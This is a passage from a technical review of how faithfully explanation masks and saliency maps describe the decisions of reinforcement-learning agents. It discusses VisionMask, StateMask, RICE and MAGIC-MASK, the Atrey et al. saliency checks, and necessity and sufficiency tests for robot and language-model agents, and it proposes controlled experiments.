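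The table gives the classifier's average softmax probability for "cat", in percent, when it saw only what each mask selected in pictures of cats.

| Mask applied | Explainer | Same network, Dabkowski and Gal's loss | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (full image) | 72.8 | 72.8 | 72.8 |
| Cat | 60.6 | 72.6 | 43.7 |
| Dog | 6.3 | 59.2 | 9.0 |
| Person | 5.7 | 54.2 | 5.9 |
| Bottle | 6.1 | 45.8 | 6.2 |
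| Car | 6.2 | 36.3 | 6.4 |

The Explainer's masks were far more specific to their class than those produced with Dabkowski and Gal's loss. With that loss, even the bottle mask left enough of the cat visible for a cat probability of 45.8%.

This result probably reflects mask size more than entropy. The two losses also have different area penalties, and Stalder and colleagues describe the masks from Dabkowski and Gal's loss as larger and less precise. Grad-CAM has no training objective for the complement, yet its figures for the wrong masks are nearly as low as the Explainer's. The test also gives the classifier the region each mask selects, so it doesn't measure whether the output on the cat mask's complement was uniform.

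### Tests with known reasoning

Insertion and deletion scores would not answer the question either, because an explainer can be trained to optimize them directly, as in *Learn to Rank* and *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026). A stronger test requires a model whose relevant inputs are known in advance.

Such tests exist for classifiers. *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar) used a synthetic benchmark in which the model's reasoning was known and controlled, and found significant limitations in existing methods. *Hide&Seek* (2026) compared learned masks with the rules that had generated six synthetic datasets, three of which include a "switch" feature. The masks followed the rules closely.

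Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, rebuilt the Atari 2600 console so that gradients can pass through it. Their two versions reproduce the memory and screen exactly in all 64 supported games. Researchers can therefore check an explanation of how the console turns a joystick movement into pixels, but the policy of an agent playing on it is still unknown. Maier and colleagues also point out that Greydanus and colleagues verified their saliency maps in only one case, where they had inserted the relevant feature themselves.

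*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) trains three agents to play the open-world game *Crafter*, each with a different reward. One seeks diamonds, one collects items and one avoids attacking monsters. The paper scores written explanations by whether a language model can use them to predict an agent's decision in a new state. The rewards are known, but the pixels each agent uses are not.

*Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares the pixels that agents attend to with those relevant to the task. Its agent scored 0.566 on a measure that combines precision and coverage, against 0.463 for the next best. But a low score could mean either that the map is inaccurate or that the agent ignores pixels that matter to the task.

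### A decisive comparison

Nobody seems to have compared complement targets on an agent whose relevant pixels are known. Researchers could build such an agent by training a network to copy a simple rule, such as the toy agent's, from drawn frames of a road. They could vary the car, the sign and the scenery independently during training, then swap each one after training to check that the network responds only to the intended patches.

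They would then train the same explainer four times for each agent, with the same states, filling, sufficiency loss and area limit. One run would aim for a uniform output on the complement, one for the base rate and one for a changed decision, while the fourth would have no complement target. Three versions of the agent would test different predictions:

- If the agent brakes for either the car or the sign, the run without a complement target should tend to select just one of them, and the other three should select both.
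- If it brakes only when it sees both, all four runs should select both.
- If it responds to cars and ignores signs, all four should select only the car. A run that also selected the sign or the scenery would be marking pixels the agent doesn't use.

These predictions separate the run with no target from the others, but intermediate mask values can also separate the three targets from each other. The table shows three outputs on the complement for the agent that brakes for either patch, when the sign is already hidden. The half-faded row uses the same assumed output as the earlier example. The two distances are KL divergences in bits, and lower is better in all three columns on the right.

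| Car in the complement | Output (accelerate, brake, left, right) | Distance from uniform | Distance from base rate | Probability of braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | 0.03, 0.91, 0.03, 0.03 | 1.42 | 1.42 | 0.91 |
| Half faded | 0.40, 0.40, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.40 |
| Hidden | 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

Only the changed-decision target, in the form that lowers the original action's probability, favours hiding the car completely. The uniform target favours the half-faded car, as in the earlier example. The base-rate target also slightly favours it, because this agent doesn't return its base rate when it sees an empty road.

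The strength of this preference depends on the base rate, which changes with how often obstacles appear. If obstacles appeared in half of the states instead of a fifth, the half-faded car would be 0.04 bits from the base rate and the hidden car 0.55 bits. The researchers should therefore repeat the comparison with different obstacle frequencies. They should also repeat the base-rate run with hidden patches filled from matching states.

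The main results would be how much of the relevant area each mask covers and how much of the mask lies outside that area. The experiment would need to compare the targets at several fixed mask sizes, and tune each target equally, to avoid the mask-size problem in the study by Phang and colleagues. Several training runs per target would show whether a difference as small as the 0.2 points in the VisionMask ablation was more than chance.

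## What a mask that passes the tests says about an agent's reasoning

Suppose a mask selects the car and the sign in one of the toy driving agent's obstacle states and passes both tests. For this fixed policy, state and fill value, the agent brakes on the full frame and still brakes on the masked input, which shows only the selected region. On the complement input, which hides that region, it gives the output required by the chosen view of necessity.

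Any policy that gives the same outputs on those three inputs also passes, regardless of how it behaves on other frames, so stronger claims about the agent need more evidence.

| Claim about the toy agent | Does the passing mask support it? | What else would test it |
|---|---|---|
| It brakes when it sees only the selected region, with this filling | Yes | Nothing |
| It gives the required output when the region is hidden, with this filling | Yes | Nothing |
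| It needs both the car and the sign | No, because the evidence may be duplicated | Hiding each one separately |
| It recognizes cars | No | Changing the car's colour, shape and position one at a time |
| It brakes for obstacles in general | No | Other states, with other obstacles |
| It decided from the current frame alone | No | Changing earlier frames or the agent's memory |
| It brakes in order to avoid a crash | No | States where braking doesn't prevent a crash |
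| Braking here affects its total reward | No | Forcing other actions and measuring the reward |
| People who see the mask will predict the agent better | No | Asking them to predict it |

Even the first two rows require running the tests on the frame in question, because VisionMask's masks failed to preserve the agent's action in about 40 of the *Super Mario Bros.* test states. Checking one mask takes only two extra runs of the agent.

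*Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) applies both tests to explanations written by language models and reports similar limits. Its scores show whether the output changes under particular edits, but they don't recover the model's internal computations. Stronger edits also produced higher necessity scores.

### Where the evidence is and what it is

A mask marks a location, and hiding that location removes all the information there at once. Suppose one agent brakes for any car and another only for red cars. In a frame with a red car, both could get the same mask and pass the same tests. The difference appears only when the car is another color, such as blue, and the second agent doesn't brake.

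In a *Seaquest* example from Zuo and colleagues, the submarine moves up, VisionMask highlights a diver, and the human explanation is that the agent wants to rescue the diver. When they erased the diver, the submarine stopped moving up, which is good evidence that the diver's pixels mattered. But the result would be the same if the agent mistook the diver for an enemy, or moved towards anything of that colour.

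*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) studied robot policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. On tasks where the scene didn't make the goal obvious, removing the instruction cut one policy's success rate from 92.6% to 5.8%, so the instruction was necessary. Yet when the instruction was "do not" followed by the task, the same policy completed the task in 29 of 30 trials, so it wasn't following the instruction's meaning.

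### One state and the general rule

Saulières separates methods that explain one action from those that explain a sequence of interactions or a whole policy. An explanation mask explains one action. It doesn't establish a general rule, such as "this agent brakes for cars", because what an agent needs can vary from state to state. The same robot policy succeeded 31.6% of the time without its instruction on tasks where the scene gave clearer clues, compared with 91.0% with it.

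Looking at more masks helps, but only to a limited extent. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) argue in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that maps of a few isolated frames reveal little about an agent's general habits. They add up the saliency of each object over a fixed set of inputs and track the totals through training. They say these totals can't establish whether the policy uses an object, so they also measure how the agent behaves when its environment changes.

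### Claims tested inside the game

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, the best-known check on this kind of inference, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) first surveyed how researchers had used saliency maps of game-playing agents. They found 46 claims in 11 papers. Forty of these proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with additional or more direct experimental evidence.

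They then tested three claims of their own, using versions of Atari games that let them change the game's state. The game draws the altered state in the usual way, so the method needs no fill value and leaves no holes in the frame.

In *Breakout*, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and a well-known claim is that agents learn to aim at a tunnel through the wall. The saliency map for one frame seemed to support this claim because it was bright around such a tunnel. If the claim were right, the bright area should follow the tunnel when the whole wall shifts sideways, but the saliency weakened when the tunnel moved left and strengthened when it moved right. Moving the ball and paddle along with the bricks didn't restore the pattern.

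The second test used *Amidar*, a game similar to Pac-Man, where the displayed score was often as salient as the player's own character. Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways, such as holding it fixed or replacing it with random numbers. The agent earned less reward, typically because it died early, but the saliency of the score hardly changed. Changes in reward and changes in saliency were only weakly correlated (0.04 to 0.27). So the saliency map correctly marked the score as important but didn't show how the agent used it.

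The third claim, that enemies in *Amidar* become more salient as they approach the player, had little support in 1,000 recorded frames, although it had looked true to people watching the game. Moving the enemies closer or further away had almost no effect on their saliency.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are good for suggesting hypotheses but don't reliably explain behaviour. However, the *Breakout* test measured the map, not the agent's play, so the agent may still aim at tunnels, perhaps only on one side. The study also covers just two games, and its maps came from older methods that weren't trained to pass sufficiency or necessity tests. A mask that passes is better evidence about the original frame, but like the older maps, it doesn't show that a general rule holds beyond that frame.

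Their remedy also applies to masks. They recommend stating a claim in three parts: what is salient, what the agent has therefore learned to represent, and what behaviour should result. For the toy agent, the claim might be "the mask selects the car, so the agent has learned to recognize cars, so it will brake for a car of any colour". Someone can then test the claim by changing the car's colour and checking whether the agent still brakes.

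Zuo and colleagues partly address this by erasing objects. In one *Super Mario Bros.* frame, erasing a brick wall changed the agent's action, while erasing the ground behind Mario, a useful control, did not. But erasing an object only tests whether its presence matters, not which of its properties do.

### Motion and memory

In the VisionMask experiments, each input to an agent is a stack of four consecutive frames (five for *VizDoom*), which lets the agent detect movement. VisionMask's formulas give each mask one value per screen position, with no separate values for the different frames.

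Suppose the toy agent received four frames and braked only when the car ahead was getting closer. A mask that selects an approaching car would keep it visible in all four frames, and the agent would brake. The complement would hide the car in all four, and the agent would accelerate. An agent that brakes for any car, whether or not it is getting closer, would give the same results. Repeating the latest frame four times would distinguish the two agents, because the car would appear to keep its distance and only the second agent would brake.

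Some agents also carry memory from one step to the next, which a mask over the current input cannot cover. For example, an agent might brake for a car only if it passed a warning sign a few seconds earlier. Once the sign is out of view, a mask that selects only the car passes both tests, although the agent would not have braked without the sign. If the memory alone were enough to make the agent brake, even an empty mask would be sufficient and no region would be necessary, which would alert a careful tester. Changing the game repeatedly does not easily solve this, because Atrey and colleagues expect their method to work poorly when an agent can remember earlier changes.

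### Goals and rewards

Two agents can take the same action for different purposes. One driving agent might earn reward for avoiding crashes and another for staying behind other cars. Both brake when a car is close ahead, and a mask of the car passes the tests for both. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) similarly notes that a bad action can come from a wrong belief about the situation or from a preference for a bad outcome, and that the behaviour may look similar in either case.

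A mask that passes the tests also doesn't show whether the action was worth explaining. Just after an agent hits the ball in Pong, it can move its paddle almost anywhere without affecting the game. A mask might correctly identify the pixels that made the agent move up, even though moving down would have worked equally well. Zuo and colleagues leave long-term goals and future rewards to later work.

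Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *StateMask*, address the question of reward directly by masking time steps instead of pixels. A second network looks at each state and outputs 0 or 1. If the output is 0, the agent acts as usual. If it is 1, the method "blinds" the agent by replacing its action with a random one, drawn uniformly from the available actions. (The numbers run the opposite way from an explanation mask, since 1 marks an *unimportant* step.)

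Let η₀ be the agent's usual expected total reward and η_b its expected total reward with the blinding. The network learns to

minimize |η_b − η₀|, while blinding at least a share c of the steps

Without the second condition, the network could get a perfect score by never blinding the agent, just as an explanation mask can pass by selecting the whole image. If c were 0.8 and a random action on a clear road did little harm, the network would learn to blind the toy agent on clear roads and let it see near obstacles.

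The absolute value can make training swing back and forth without settling, because the network raises η_b whenever it's too low and lowers it whenever it's too high. Cheng and colleagues therefore limit each update so that, in theory, the gap never grows.

VisionMask requires the agent itself to produce a nearly uniform action distribution, whereas StateMask replaces the agent's actions with random ones and measures only the effect on reward. With StateMask, the agent always sees an ordinary game frame, so there is no fill value to choose, although random actions may lead it into unusual situations.

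Across ten games, the blinded agents' total reward differed from the original by 5.17% on average and 14.98% at most. Cheng and colleagues also forced random actions during the stretches that each method ranked as most important. In every game, the reward changed more when they did this to the stretches StateMask chose than to those chosen by three other methods. They acknowledge that StateMask may miss steps whose good and bad effects cancel out, just as opposing clues can cancel out in a test against the base rate.

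### Simpler and multi-agent versions of StateMask

A year later, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RICE*, removed the absolute value. They assume that in every state, a random action is on average no better than the agent's own. Blinding can then never raise the expected reward, so η_b ≤ η₀, and minimizing the gap is the same as maximizing η_b. To stop the network from never blinding the agent, they add a small bonus α to the reward for each blinded step:

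R′ = R + α × (1 if the step is blinded, 0 if not)

An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can train this version. Its explanations were about as faithful as StateMask's, and training took 16.8% less time on average.

The assumption is strong because it has to hold in every state. Suppose an agent plays well overall but always takes the wrong turn at one junction. A random action there would raise its reward, so the simplified network would learn to blind the agent there and mark the junction as unimportant. With StateMask's absolute value, a large gain counts as a change, just as a large loss does. In the earlier paper, Cheng and colleagues compared their objective with simply maximizing the blinded agent's reward and found that theirs explained poorly trained agents more faithfully. This matters for RICE, which is meant to find critical states in imperfect agents and improve the agents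 from there.

Maliha and Hougen (2025), in *MAGIC-MASK*, extend the idea to several agents that share information about which states they have already randomized. Each agent follows its policy when its mask value is above 0.5 and otherwise acts uniformly at random. The stated aim is again to preserve reward, but the main loss for the mask is

(average mask value − 0.5)²

This objective doesn't depend on reward, and a mask that marks half the steps at random would minimize it. The published algorithm adds a term for preserving reward, so its ability to identify critical steps must come from that term.

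MAGIC-MASK also trains the policies together with the masks, so it doesn't explain a fixed agent. When Maliha and Hougen randomized the actions at the steps each method had marked as critical, reward fell by 15% to 16% for MAGIC-MASK and by about 12% for StateMask. The two methods had produced different agents, though, so the larger fall may be due more to the agents than to the explanations.

### Robots and language-model agents

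Recent work applies necessity and sufficiency tests to other kinds of agents, and the results depend just as much on the exact intervention. *VLA-Trace* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested robot policies by blocking the internal connections that carry information from one part of the network to another. On one set of tasks, a policy succeeded 96.0% of the time normally and 96.5% of the time when the connections from the instruction were blocked while it generated movements, which might suggest that it didn't need the instruction.

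But the policy had already combined the instruction with the image at an earlier stage. Blocking that earlier step cut its success rate to 11.5%. On another set of tasks, blocking the earlier step reduced the success rate to zero. Also blocking later access to the instruction raised it to 71.5%. Shi and colleagues sensibly describe their results as necessity "under this defined intervention".

*Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents* (Jia, 2026) tested language-model agents on prompts with several fields, one of which determined the correct choice among six actions. That field clearly passed the necessity test when removing it cut one model's accuracy from 99.8% to 3.7%. It also passed the sufficiency test in a separate experiment with two other models, where the field alone gave 100% accuracy, the same as the full prompt.

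However, the decisive field contained the code for the action, so a model could succeed by copying it. The tests show that the models' actions followed the field, and Jia explicitly rules out conclusions about hidden reasoning. Jia also swapped in the decisive field from a different case, and one model's action matched the new field 95.8% of the time. This swap is more informative than removing the field because it shows that the action depends on the field's contents. The equivalent for an explanation mask would be to replace the selected region with the same region from another frame.

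*PAPO-VLA* (2026) uses sufficiency and necessity to train robots, giving more weight to the planning actions that score well on both. The average success rate was 96% with both criteria, 89% without necessity, 87% without sufficiency and 76% with neither. The criteria therefore seem to pick out different things, but higher success rates aren't evidence that anyone understands the robots better.

### What VisionMask's human study measured

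The figure of over 89% from VisionMask's user study measures approval, because participants only said whether a mask seemed reasonable and matched their own understanding. They didn't have to predict what the agent would do, and they saw no masks from another method or deliberately wrong masks for comparison.

The question also favours masks that confirm what people already believe. Someone who expected a Pong agent to watch the ball might well have answered no to the map by Greydanus and colleagues, which showed otherwise. Yet such surprises make an explanation valuable.

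StateMask's user study compared four explanation methods. Its 41 participants watched videos of a game with the critical steps marked by each method, and chose the explanation that best matched their intuition. StateMask received 71% of the votes for a nearly optimal agent and 59% for a weaker one. But the study still used intuition as the standard, which may be a worse guide to a weak agent because its reasons for acting are more likely to be strange.

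A more useful study would give masks to only some participants and then ask everyone to predict the agent's action in new frames. Shitole and colleagues used similar prediction questions for image classifiers. For the toy agent, the frames should include a car without a sign and a sign without a car, since people who have learned only that "it brakes for obstacles like these" would have to guess. A third group could see masks made for a different agent. If they approved of those masks just as often, approval would be very weak evidence.
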